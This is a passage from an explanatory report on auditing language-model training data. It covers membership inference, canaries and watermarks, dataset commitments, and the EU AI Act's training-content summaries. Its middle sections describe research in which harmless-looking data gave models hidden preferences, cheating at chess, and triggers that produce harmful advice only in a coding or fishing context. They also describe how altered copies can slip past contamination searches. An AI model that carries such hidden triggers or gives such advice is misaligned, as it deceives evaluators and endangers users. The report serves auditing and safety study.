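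| A model trained on the original data in a different order | Someone with the developer's data, recipe and enough computing power | 0.745 |
| The same training run without the added documents | Only the experimenters | 0.767 |

Even the test in the last row caught only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. At those rates, fewer than 1% of flagged documents would be real members if 0.2% of the candidates were members, compared with 79% if half were.

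This is difficult partly because training on some documents also makes the model better at predicting similar ones. Most of the added text came from scientific papers. Training on it raised the average log-likelihood of papers that the researchers had held out by 0.042 per token, and that of papers in the training data by only 0.023 more. A tester with no comparable unused papers could easily mistake the general improvement for a sign that a paper was in the training data.

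Some types of text are easier to detect than others, and repetition also makes a text easier to detect. With a threshold set for each type of document, the test detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but 5.5% of full scientific papers. In a smaller experiment with about 100 pairs at each level of repetition, it detected 14% of papers the model had seen twice and 79% of those it had seen eight times. A bestselling book with many copies online is therefore a better candidate for the test than a blog post that appeared once.

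Results on larger models are similar. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched texts from the training data with texts outside it for date, quality and vocabulary, and confirmed that a classifier without access to the model could not separate them. It ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The best test had an average AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematics problems were by far the easiest to detect. Performance improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off.

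Fine-tuning data can be hard to detect, even though there is less of it than pretraining data and the model sees it last. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on more than 2.5 million examples. The best test averaged an AUC of 0.558 over the stages of fine-tuning, although it reached 0.758 on general questions after the first stage. They attribute the better results of earlier studies partly to small datasets that the models had trained on several times.

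Most of the tests in these experiments use token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that needs only the model's replies. It gives the model the beginning of a text, collects several continuations and measures how much they overlap with the real one. But *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki and Kanoulas, 2026) compared leading tests that work without access to the model's internals, and all had AUCs of about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

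### Why the error rate is unknown

In a lawsuit, an author would have to show that the test rarely gives a positive result when the developer did not use the text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can show this for a commercial model. The false-positive rate is the chance that the model would score as high on the text if the developer had left it out of the training data. Measuring that rate would mean training the model repeatedly without the text, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do that.

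Testers usually substitute texts they know the model did not see, such as newer articles, but these differ in date. A newspaper could instead use unpublished drafts of its own articles. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that other sites quote and discuss a published article, so the model may predict it better than a draft even if the developer excluded the article itself.

In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership inference tests often flag records that were not in the training data but closely resemble ones that were. They anticipated that a developer accused of using a particular record could demonstrate this to a judge and argue that the test flagged the record only because the training data contained a similar one.

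### When a model completes a text it was not trained on

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept a model's word-for-word reproduction of a long passage as evidence of what it was trained on, even without access to the data, because chance is not a plausible explanation. This argument is also intuitive, but what it proves depends on what counts as being in the training data.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained language models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text (*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, 2025). They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 passages exactly. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

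The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. The researchers looked up a random selection of these and found near-copies of every one in the original data, with small differences that had kept the filter from matching them. They also tried a much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a listed passage. With this filter, the model still completed about 1% of the passages, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

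These results show that a search for matching sequences, the usual way to look for test questions in training data, can report that a text is absent when the model has effectively learned it. They do not show that models invent long, distinctive passages by coincidence, so a model's completion of an author's passage is still good evidence that the developer used the text or something very close to it, provided that the passage isn't a simple pattern. The completion does not show which copy the developer used.

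A developer could also exploit this gap deliberately, by training on altered copies of test questions and then truthfully reporting that a search had found no overlap. The researchers took a news article, a social media post and a blog post, all too recent to be in the models' original training data, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. In some copies they replaced tokens at short intervals with random ones, and in others they switched letters between upper and lower case. After fine-tuning on these copies, several models could complete the original text, although the copies contained no long sequence from it.

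### Markers and watermarks

Data owners who prepare before publishing can later test, with a known error rate, whether a model was trained on their data. The idea comes from privacy research, explained in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023), in which researchers insert secret strings, or canaries, into training data and try to extract them from the model. Zhang, Das and colleagues propose a version in which a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The publisher later compares the probability the model assigns to the real number with the probabilities it assigns to other numbers the publisher could have drawn.

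If the model never saw the number, the real one is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. For *N* possible numbers, the chance that it ranks among the top *k* is therefore:

FPR ≤ *k*/*N*

Suppose the publisher compares the real number with 9,999 random alternatives, and the model assigns the highest probability to the real one. If the model wasn't trained on that number, the chance of this result is at most 1 in 10,000. The publisher can calculate this without knowing what else was in the training data or training another model, because it chose the real number at random itself.

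The publisher still needs the model's token probabilities. It also has to add the number before the developer collects the article, so this method does not work for books and articles already online. The method guarantees few false accusations, but it can miss actual use, because a model may not memorize a number that appears only once in its training data, and a developer may remove such numbers when cleaning the data. If another site copied the article with its number, a positive result would not show which site the developer had used.

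A watermark spreads the random choice through the text, where it is harder to remove. For example, suppose a writer finds 100 places where either of two words would do, and flips a coin to choose each one. If the model never trained on the text or a copy of it, its probabilities cannot depend on the coin flips, so it should give the published word the higher probability in about 50 places. The chance of 70 or more is about 1 in 25,000. The writer has to accept whichever words the coin flips select, and again needs access to the model's probabilities.

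Developers can also limit what any such test can detect by training with differential privacy, which formally guarantees that a single record has little influence on the trained model. Under a guarantee of strength *ε*, where smaller values mean more privacy, every membership test's true-positive rate is at most *e*^*ε* times its false-positive rate. With *ε* = 1, a test with a false-positive rate of 1% can identify at most 2.7% of the training records. This protects people whose personal data are in the training set, but makes it harder for an author to show that a developer used her work.

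### Testing a whole collection

An author with many works, or a publisher with an archive, can combine weak evidence from each work. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the AUC rose from 0.767 for single documents to 0.949 when they compared the average scores of ten members and ten non-members, and to 0.990 with 20 of each. With the best reference model, they needed 13 matched pairs to detect training on the collection 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. With only the published model from before that training stage, they needed 87 pairs.

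These numbers apply only if each document has a partner that differs from it only by chance. Most archives have no such partners, because a publisher doesn't usually write two similar articles and choose at random which to publish. Without them, averaging over more articles can make the publisher more confident in a false accusation, because the model may predict all articles of a certain kind well after training on similar ones.

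A developer could help others test what its model was trained on by providing token probabilities and an earlier version of the model. It could also publish its data and training recipe so that others could train a good reference model, but then anyone could search the data and would hardly need a test.

### Cryptographic commitments

A developer can instead make a cryptographic commitment to its dataset, which lets it keep the data private but prevents it from changing its account of the data later. It hashes every document, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash is left. It publishes this final hash before any dispute arises. Changing, adding or removing a document would produce a different final hash.

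If an author later asks about an article, the developer can prove that it is in the dataset by revealing the hashes that connect it to the published hash. For a dataset of 3.2 billion documents, like OLMo's, that takes 32 hashes. If the developer sorted the document hashes first, it can also prove that an article is absent by revealing the two neighbouring hashes that the article's hash would fall between. In effect, this provides the yes-or-no membership access that Shen and colleagues describe, with answers the author can check.

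But the answers only cover exact files. A copy with a different headline or one missing comma has a different hash, so the developer could prove that an article is absent even though the dataset contains a near-copy. Hashing short overlapping passages instead of whole documents would catch more copies, but not paraphrases or translations.

The commitment also doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on this dataset and nothing else. To check that, an auditor could start from copies of the model saved during training, rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training on the committed data, and see whether each result matches the next saved copy. The auditor would need the developer's code, similar hardware and confidential access to some of the data. Unlike a membership test, a commitment therefore depends on the developer's cooperation both before and after training. A developer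 that wants to hide its sources has little reason to cooperate unless a customer or a law requires it.

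## Training data that look harmless and change a model's behaviour

Even an auditor who read all the training data could not reliably predict how the model would behave. Two experiments published in 2025 show why. The first used data that contained nothing a reader would object to. A careful reader could have found the faults in the second experiment's data, but would have been unlikely to expect their effects.

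### A preference passed on through numbers

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher a system prompt saying that it loved owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, without the prompt, on the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, this student often chose the owl.

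Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with cats and an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, collecting 2,000 answers in each condition. The original model chose the cat 3.1% of the time. The student trained on numbers from a teacher prompted to love cats chose it 91.1% of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without that prompt, chose it 2.9% of the time, so fine-tuning on numbers does not by itself make a model choose the cat more often.

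The signal seems to depend largely on accidental connections inside a particular model, rather than on a meaning in the numbers that readers overlook. An overlooked meaning might be, for example, that a cat-loving model writes more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested for this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should disrupt learned associations such as this one, but the preference passed on more strongly, by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. Cloud and colleagues had also asked other language models to find the trait in the data, without success.

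### Why the student has to start from the same model

Li and colleagues also ran a simpler version with small image classifiers. They trained a teacher model to recognise handwritten digits and gave it some extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. They then trained a student model only to match those extra outputs on images of random noise. A student that started from the same weights as the teacher classified 75.16% of real digits correctly, while one that started from different weights got 9.52%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

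A short calculation explains most of this. Let *θ*₀ be the weights that teacher and student both start from, and let Δ be the small shift that gives the teacher its trait. Let *f* be the model's outputs on the training prompts, in this case the numbers. The Jacobian *J* is a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by:

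*f*(*θ*₀ + Δ) − *f*(*θ*₀) ≈ *J*Δ

Training reduces half the squared length of this gap. With step size *η*, the student's first step is therefore:

*δ* ≈ *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ

The inner product of *δ* and Δ is positive if the two changes point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in opposite ones:

Δ · *δ* ≈ *η*Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = *η*‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher's shift Δ, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step that lowered some loss *L*, then Δ points down the slope of *L*, so the student's step also lowers *L* or leaves it unchanged.

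Suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*. Its preference for owls increases with *b*, and its number output is *a* + *b*. The teacher has *b* raised by 1, which raises its number output by 1. Training the student to match that output raises *a* and *b* equally, so the student's preference for owls also increases. In a second model, the preference for owls also increases with *b*, but the number output is *a* − *b*. If this model has to raise its number output to match the teacher's, training raises *a* and lowers *b*, which reduces its preference for owls. When the teacher and student are unrelated models with billions of weights, there is no reason for such effects to add up to a shift towards the teacher's preferences.

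The calculation holds for small shifts and guarantees the direction of the effect but not its size. It also assumes that the teacher's weights changed, whereas the owl-loving teacher only had a prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the prompt, the student hardly picked up the preference. They also tested 16 animals in Qwen. For four of them, adding the vector directly did not change the model's preferences, and the student picked up none of those four preferences.

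In larger models, too, a student mostly has to start from the same model as its teacher to pick up the teacher's behaviour from unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and then had it answer unrelated questions. In the best set-up, training on those answers raised a Qwen student's letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, went from 9.8% to 9.5%, although it reached 80.9% when the researchers taught it the task directly.

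In one apparent exception, an experiment called phantom transfer, the teacher wrote ordinary prose answers, and students built on other models picked up its preferences. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work traced this to faint hints in the text, which people and language models could often identify by reading it. The paper also found weak transfer of number-based preferences between different models.

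### The same data, trained differently

Feng and colleagues trained two student models on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student whose weights were all adjusted in fine-tuning chose the cat 3% of the time. The other chose it 87% of the time. It was trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent ways it can alter the model, and here the rank was 1, the lowest possible.

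Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly when they used 500,000 sequences. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that subliminal learning exists only because of LoRA, since it disappeared under full fine-tuning and was strongest at middle ranks. Feng and colleagues showed that the peak at middle ranks came from using one learning rate (the size of the training steps) for every rank. They reported each student at whichever learning rate produced the strongest preference, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to what a typical developer would see.

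Another of Nief and colleagues' findings still stands, and it shows that testers can miss most of a change in behaviour if they leave out the system prompt used in training. They used Qwen's standard system prompt when training a student model from a teacher model that favoured wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals with that prompt and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

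Dubiński and colleagues used number sequences to pass on a tendency to cheat, which is more harmful than a liking for wolves. They steered a teacher model to hack a chess program instead of playing fairly, and had it write 100,000 sequences. Student models trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. These figures are rough because they come from three students playing 64 games each, but the gap is far too large to be noise.

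The chess students were trained on the numbers and also on the probabilities that the teacher gave to as many as 32 possible tokens at each position. This is realistic for distillation, but a person reading the text would not see those probabilities. Text alone can also pass on a complex behaviour, though less efficiently. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained with the probabilities did the same in 23.5% of cases after 90,000 number sequences, while a student trained on text alone needed 4.5 million sequences to reach 17% at best.

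*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, so a few stray sequences on a web page are unlikely to have this effect. Large sets of model-written training data pose a greater risk. For those, a datasheet entry naming the model that wrote the data would be more useful than a close reading of the text, because it would show whether that model shares a starting point with the one being trained.

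### Insecure code and harmful advice

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples that include telling users to electrocute themselves and suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

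The study had two main controls. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned. An auditor who looked only at the code could not have told the harmful dataset from the second control.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated the comparison between secure and insecure code in four models. GPT-4o graded 30 answers to each of the eight questions on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

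| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every model's score. Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so part of their decline may come from fine-tuning in general.

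Training data other than code can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice made the model misaligned, and the corresponding good advice did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for ways to make money fast with suggestions that included robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to find by reading the data, made the model slightly more misaligned than obviously wrong advice did.

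The apparent size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it. Domingues and colleagues point out that most studies use a few dozen questions at most, and that changing the grader or the pass mark changes the result. Their benchmark has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, and excludes items on the subject of the training data. They applied it to eight models and 13 harmful datasets, 12 of which had a harmless counterpart with the same prompts. Models trained on the harmless versions showed almost no misalignment, so the effect still appears under a stricter test. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways.

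*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more fragile than earlier work had implied. A small number of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because the good answers differed in length from the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the models could again cycle repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

### Why narrow training spreads

Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching version was harmless because its assistant had an innocent reason to write flawed code. An assistant that slips flaws into code without being asked looks malicious, and the model may learn to be malicious in general.

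Wang and colleagues found evidence for a similar account inside GPT-4o. They used software that breaks a model's internal activity into features, and looked for the ones that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. One of these normally responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In this account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes the model more likely to imitate villains, so it also behaves like them in other ways.

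Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models to fill in a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code, so a good part of the increase was not specific to insecure code. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unsettled, because researchers have tested each explanation with different models and data.

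### Small shares and hidden triggers

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in training sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Smaller shares are not necessarily safe, because a small number of documents can alter a large model's behaviour. A summary that describes training data only by percentages can therefore miss the documents that affect behaviour most.

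Mixing harmful training examples with ordinary ones can also hide the resulting misalignment from standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to write its answers as Python strings, as in a coding task. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

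The teaching dataset also had a hidden trigger. GPT-4.1 trained on it still passed the standard questions, but when the researchers presented them as material for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

Further training on good examples has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment in a model trained on insecure code to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained such a model on 10,000 helpful conversations, and its misalignment rate on the standard questions was also about 0.1%. With the Python prompt, the rate was 0.41%, which is still low but higher than the original model's rate of zero.

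### What filtering can achieve

Removing training data does change a model's behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when a quarter of the health advice in its training data was bad, but not when all of it was good, so filtering out the bad quarter would probably have prevented the problem. Removing an ability is harder. Suppose a developer takes cyberattack material out of a model's training data, and the model's score on a hacking test falls from 90% to 80%. The model now fails twice as many tasks, but it can still do most of them. A drop this small would not be surprising, because hacking draws on general programming skill, which a developer would want to keep.

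Filtering works best when the unwanted ability depends on material that a filter can detect. Security software can detect many flaws in code, so a developer could remove most of the insecure examples from a dataset, but the rest could still affect the model's behaviour. Suppose half of 1,000 examples are insecure and the filter removes 90% of those. The cleaned set has 550 examples, of which 50, or 9%, are insecure. Dubiński and colleagues found hidden triggers in models trained on mixtures with as little as 5% insecure code.

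Filtering text by its meaning does not prevent subliminal learning, since the number sequences had already passed such a filter. A developer could instead filter by origin, excluding text written by any model that shares the student's starting point and may have an unwanted trait. The developer would need to know where the text came from, which is rarely possible for pages copied from the web.

### Tracing behaviour back to examples

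A developer can wait until a model misbehaves and then look for the training examples responsible, instead of reading the data in advance. Attribution methods try to estimate which examples caused the behaviour, whereas OLMoTrace only finds training text that matches the model's output.

One simple method uses the same kind of first-order reasoning as the calculation for subliminal learning. Let *L*(*q*) be the model's loss on the output in question, which is low when that output is likely, and let *L*(*z*) be its loss on a training example. The gradient ∇*L* lists how the loss changes with each weight. A training step on *z* moves the weights by −*η*∇*L*(*z*), so it changes the loss on the output by about:

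−*η*∇*L*(*q*) · ∇*L*(*z*)

If the two gradients point the same way, training on *z* made the output more likely. With *η* = 0.1 and gradients of (1, 2) and (2, 1), the inner product is 4 and the loss falls by 0.4. If the second gradient is (2, −1) instead, the inner product is 0 and training on *z* has no effect on the loss. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi et al., 2020) adds up such terms over several copies of the model saved during training.

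Computing a gradient for an example takes about as much computation as training on it once. If a model saw its pretraining data only once, scoring all of that data against a single saved copy of the model would therefore take roughly as much computation as pretraining did. Influence functions also account for how the rest of the data would limit the shift in the weights if an example were missing. Calculating them exactly requires a table with one row and one column for every weight. For a model with seven billion weights, the table would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to use approximations.

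Checking these estimates requires retraining the model without the highest-ranked examples. Few can afford to do this more than once for a large model, if at all. The result also depends on what else is in the data. If 50 pages have the same effect on the model, removing any one of them changes nothing, even though together they cause the behaviour. Near-copies cause the same difficulty, as in the deletion experiments by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues.

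Developers can reduce the work by examining only the fine-tuning data or a sample of the other training data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that control misalignment. Strengthening one of them could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that models learn bad characters in pretraining, but confirming it would require pretraining a model without such stories.

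Tracing a behaviour to the right training data may do little to explain it. Hadley and Gultepe observe that someone who traced a model's preference for owls to the right number sequences would still not see what the numbers had to do with owls. They had some success using the model itself to interpret the data. When they used a steering vector to create the teacher's preference, the original model's average gradient on the teacher's numbers correlated with that vector. An auditor could compute this gradient before any fine-tuning, but would need a list of candidate traits to compare it with.

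### What still has to be tested

Reading the data can show, for example, whether they include a benchmark's answers. It can also show testers which prompts to try. A tester would have no reason to ask a chatbot about boredom on a fishing trip without knowing that its training data included poisoned fish recipes. The same applies to the Python format and the classroom setting, so outsiders who cannot see the data are likely to miss faults of this kind even if they run many tests.

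Examining the model's internal activity can also give some warning. In the mixtures that Wang and colleagues tested, the feature linked to villainous characters became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model's misalignment score was still zero. But a developer with an unfamiliar dataset would not know, as they did, which fault to look for.

None of this shows how often a finished model will misbehave. In the cat experiment, identical data produced results of 3% or 87% depending on the fine-tuning method, so a developer who changes only that method has to repeat the output tests, even if an auditor has already approved every example.

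## The EU's public summaries of training content

Most developers keep their training data private, and few have a commercial reason to describe it in detail. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires a public summary for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include large language models. Under Article 53(1)(d), anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, whom the Act calls a provider, must publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". This duty also applies to providers who give their models away under open licences.

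The summary is meant to help people, especially copyright holders, exercise their legal rights. The Act's preamble describes it as comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, and requires it to take account of trade secrets. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) turned these instructions into a form that every provider must use. The notice also lists others who might benefit, such as researchers, people whose personal data a developer collected, and companies that build products on someone else's model.

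### What the template requires

The form has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model, and gives the size, types and languages of the training data. The second lists the sources. In the third, the provider explains how it removed illegal content and respected opt-outs. (EU copyright law lets developers copy works for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right.) All three parts cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning.

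Providers report the size of each type of data in one of three bands. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle band would include both C4, with 156 billion tokens, and the OLMo training data, which is about 30 times as large, with 4.6 trillion. Providers don't have to disclose how much of the data came from each source.

How much it must disclose about a source depends on the kind of source.

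| Source | What the provider has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, with links where available, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it used any, and of what type, such as text or images |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages its own crawlers collected | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and a list of the largest domains |
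| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products |
| Data generated by AI models | The names of those models if they are on the market, otherwise some information about them |
| Anything else | A description |

These differences protect trade secrets. The Commission says it requires so little about licensed data because rights holders already know about the deals they signed. This reason is less convincing when a publisher or collecting society signed on an author's behalf.

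A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type that the provider used. For a provider that used 5 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 150 billion tokens, so the provider would have to name C4 but could leave out anything slightly smaller. Benchmarks are far below this threshold, and the form has no question about train–test overlap. Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned, and a public dataset of that size could also go unnamed.

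The entry on data from other AI models is more useful for predicting behaviour, because it can show whether a student model has the same starting point as its teacher and so might pick up the teacher's hidden preferences.

### Listing the domains in an imagined crawl

Suppose a large company's crawler collects text from 2 million websites. The company ranks the sites by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%, or 200,000 sites. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is lower, so for the same crawl it would list 1,000.

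If the 200,000 listed sites supplied 90% of the text, the other 1.8 million supplied 500 billion tokens, an average of about 280,000 each, which is more than most novels contain. A novelist who had put a whole book on her own website might not find the site listed, even if the company had used the entire book. The list also gives only main domain names, such as example.com, so a blogger on a shared platform would see only the platform's name.

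The rule is less clear for a crawl that includes several types of data. The company has to rank the sites "in a representative manner across all modalities", meaning types of data such as text and images. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), a critique from a group that had proposed its own template, objects that the Commission doesn't define "representative" or specify a unit of size. Suppose 1.9 million of the sites supplied only text and 100,000 supplied only images. The company could produce very different lists of 200,000 names:

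| Method of ranking | Text sites listed | Image sites listed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of each type | 190,000 | 10,000 |
| All together, by a measure on which every image site is larger than every text site | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| All together, by a measure on which every image site is smaller | 200,000 | 0 |

The last list would be hard to defend as representative, but a photographer challenging it would have no official definition to cite. Open Future had proposed separate lists for each type of data.

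A company that gets its web pages from Common Crawl doesn't have to list their domains, because Common Crawl counts as a public dataset. Outsiders can look up what a particular copy of Common Crawl contains, but not which pages the company kept after filtering.

The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain. This would give outsiders a limited form of the yes-or-no access that Shen and colleagues describe. Scottish Legal News' *The EU's AI training data template* points out that providers are not legally required to answer.

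### What providers have published

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers must publish the summary no later than the model's release. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027. They may leave gaps if the information is lost or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, but must state and justify each gap. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce these requirements until 2 August 2026.

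For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them began. They found four, plus a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but did not mention the law. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

The researchers graded the documents by dividing the template into 242 small checks, or metrics. The field for a provider's name and contact details, for example, became two checks. Each check receives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, which is weighted by importance and counts towards one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade, and accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade. One researcher scored each document and another verified the scores.

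The grading leaves out checks that don't apply to a model, so a provider with simple data can get a high grade for a short document. Bria AI, which trains its image model only on licensed data, had little to disclose and scored 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness. A high grade therefore shows that a provider completed the form well, even if readers learned little about the data.

The Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. Some sections were missing, and some answers did not address the question. Microsoft answered a question about public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Other summaries lost points for smaller faults. The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, referred readers to research papers for details of its datasets, and the web page for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 was hard to save.

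Many more summaries have appeared since then. The researchers' website, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 on 2 December 2026, of which it had graded 64. These are some of the grades, on a scale from A+ to F:

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
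| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Ten summaries received at least a B+ for both transparency and usefulness. They came from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, Bria AI, Hugging Face and Domyn, none of which is among the largest laboratories. All 19 graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta received C or C+ for transparency and C or D+ for usefulness.

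The large laboratories mostly lost points for vagueness. The AI Accountability Lab gave GPT-5.5's summary 68% for transparency and 48% for usefulness. The summary follows the template's structure, but it lost points mainly because its answers were too general. In its August 2026 review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the lab found that most providers named Common Crawl without specifying which of its dated copies they had used. No provider named the websites it had crawled, although the template explicitly requires providers to name the largest ones.

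The researchers also count optional fields, to reward providers who go beyond the minimum, so a provider can get a low grade without having broken the law. The graders assess the document and cannot compare it with the private training data, so a false summary could earn an A if it is clear and complete.

The site also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the researchers couldn't find one. Fourteen are Google's and four are IBM's. IBM met every criterion on how companies build their models in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a missing summary doesn't necessarily mean that a company is secretive. The list is preliminary, and some of these models may not need their own summary, because one document can cover several models if their answers are identical. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is meant to cover that model and all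 later releases in its "lifecycle". *Recommendations* (2026) proposes a central website for summaries because the researchers had so much trouble finding them.

### The first requests for information

OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July 2026, about three months after the model's launch and four days before enforcement began. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines mattered more than the duty to publish. A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

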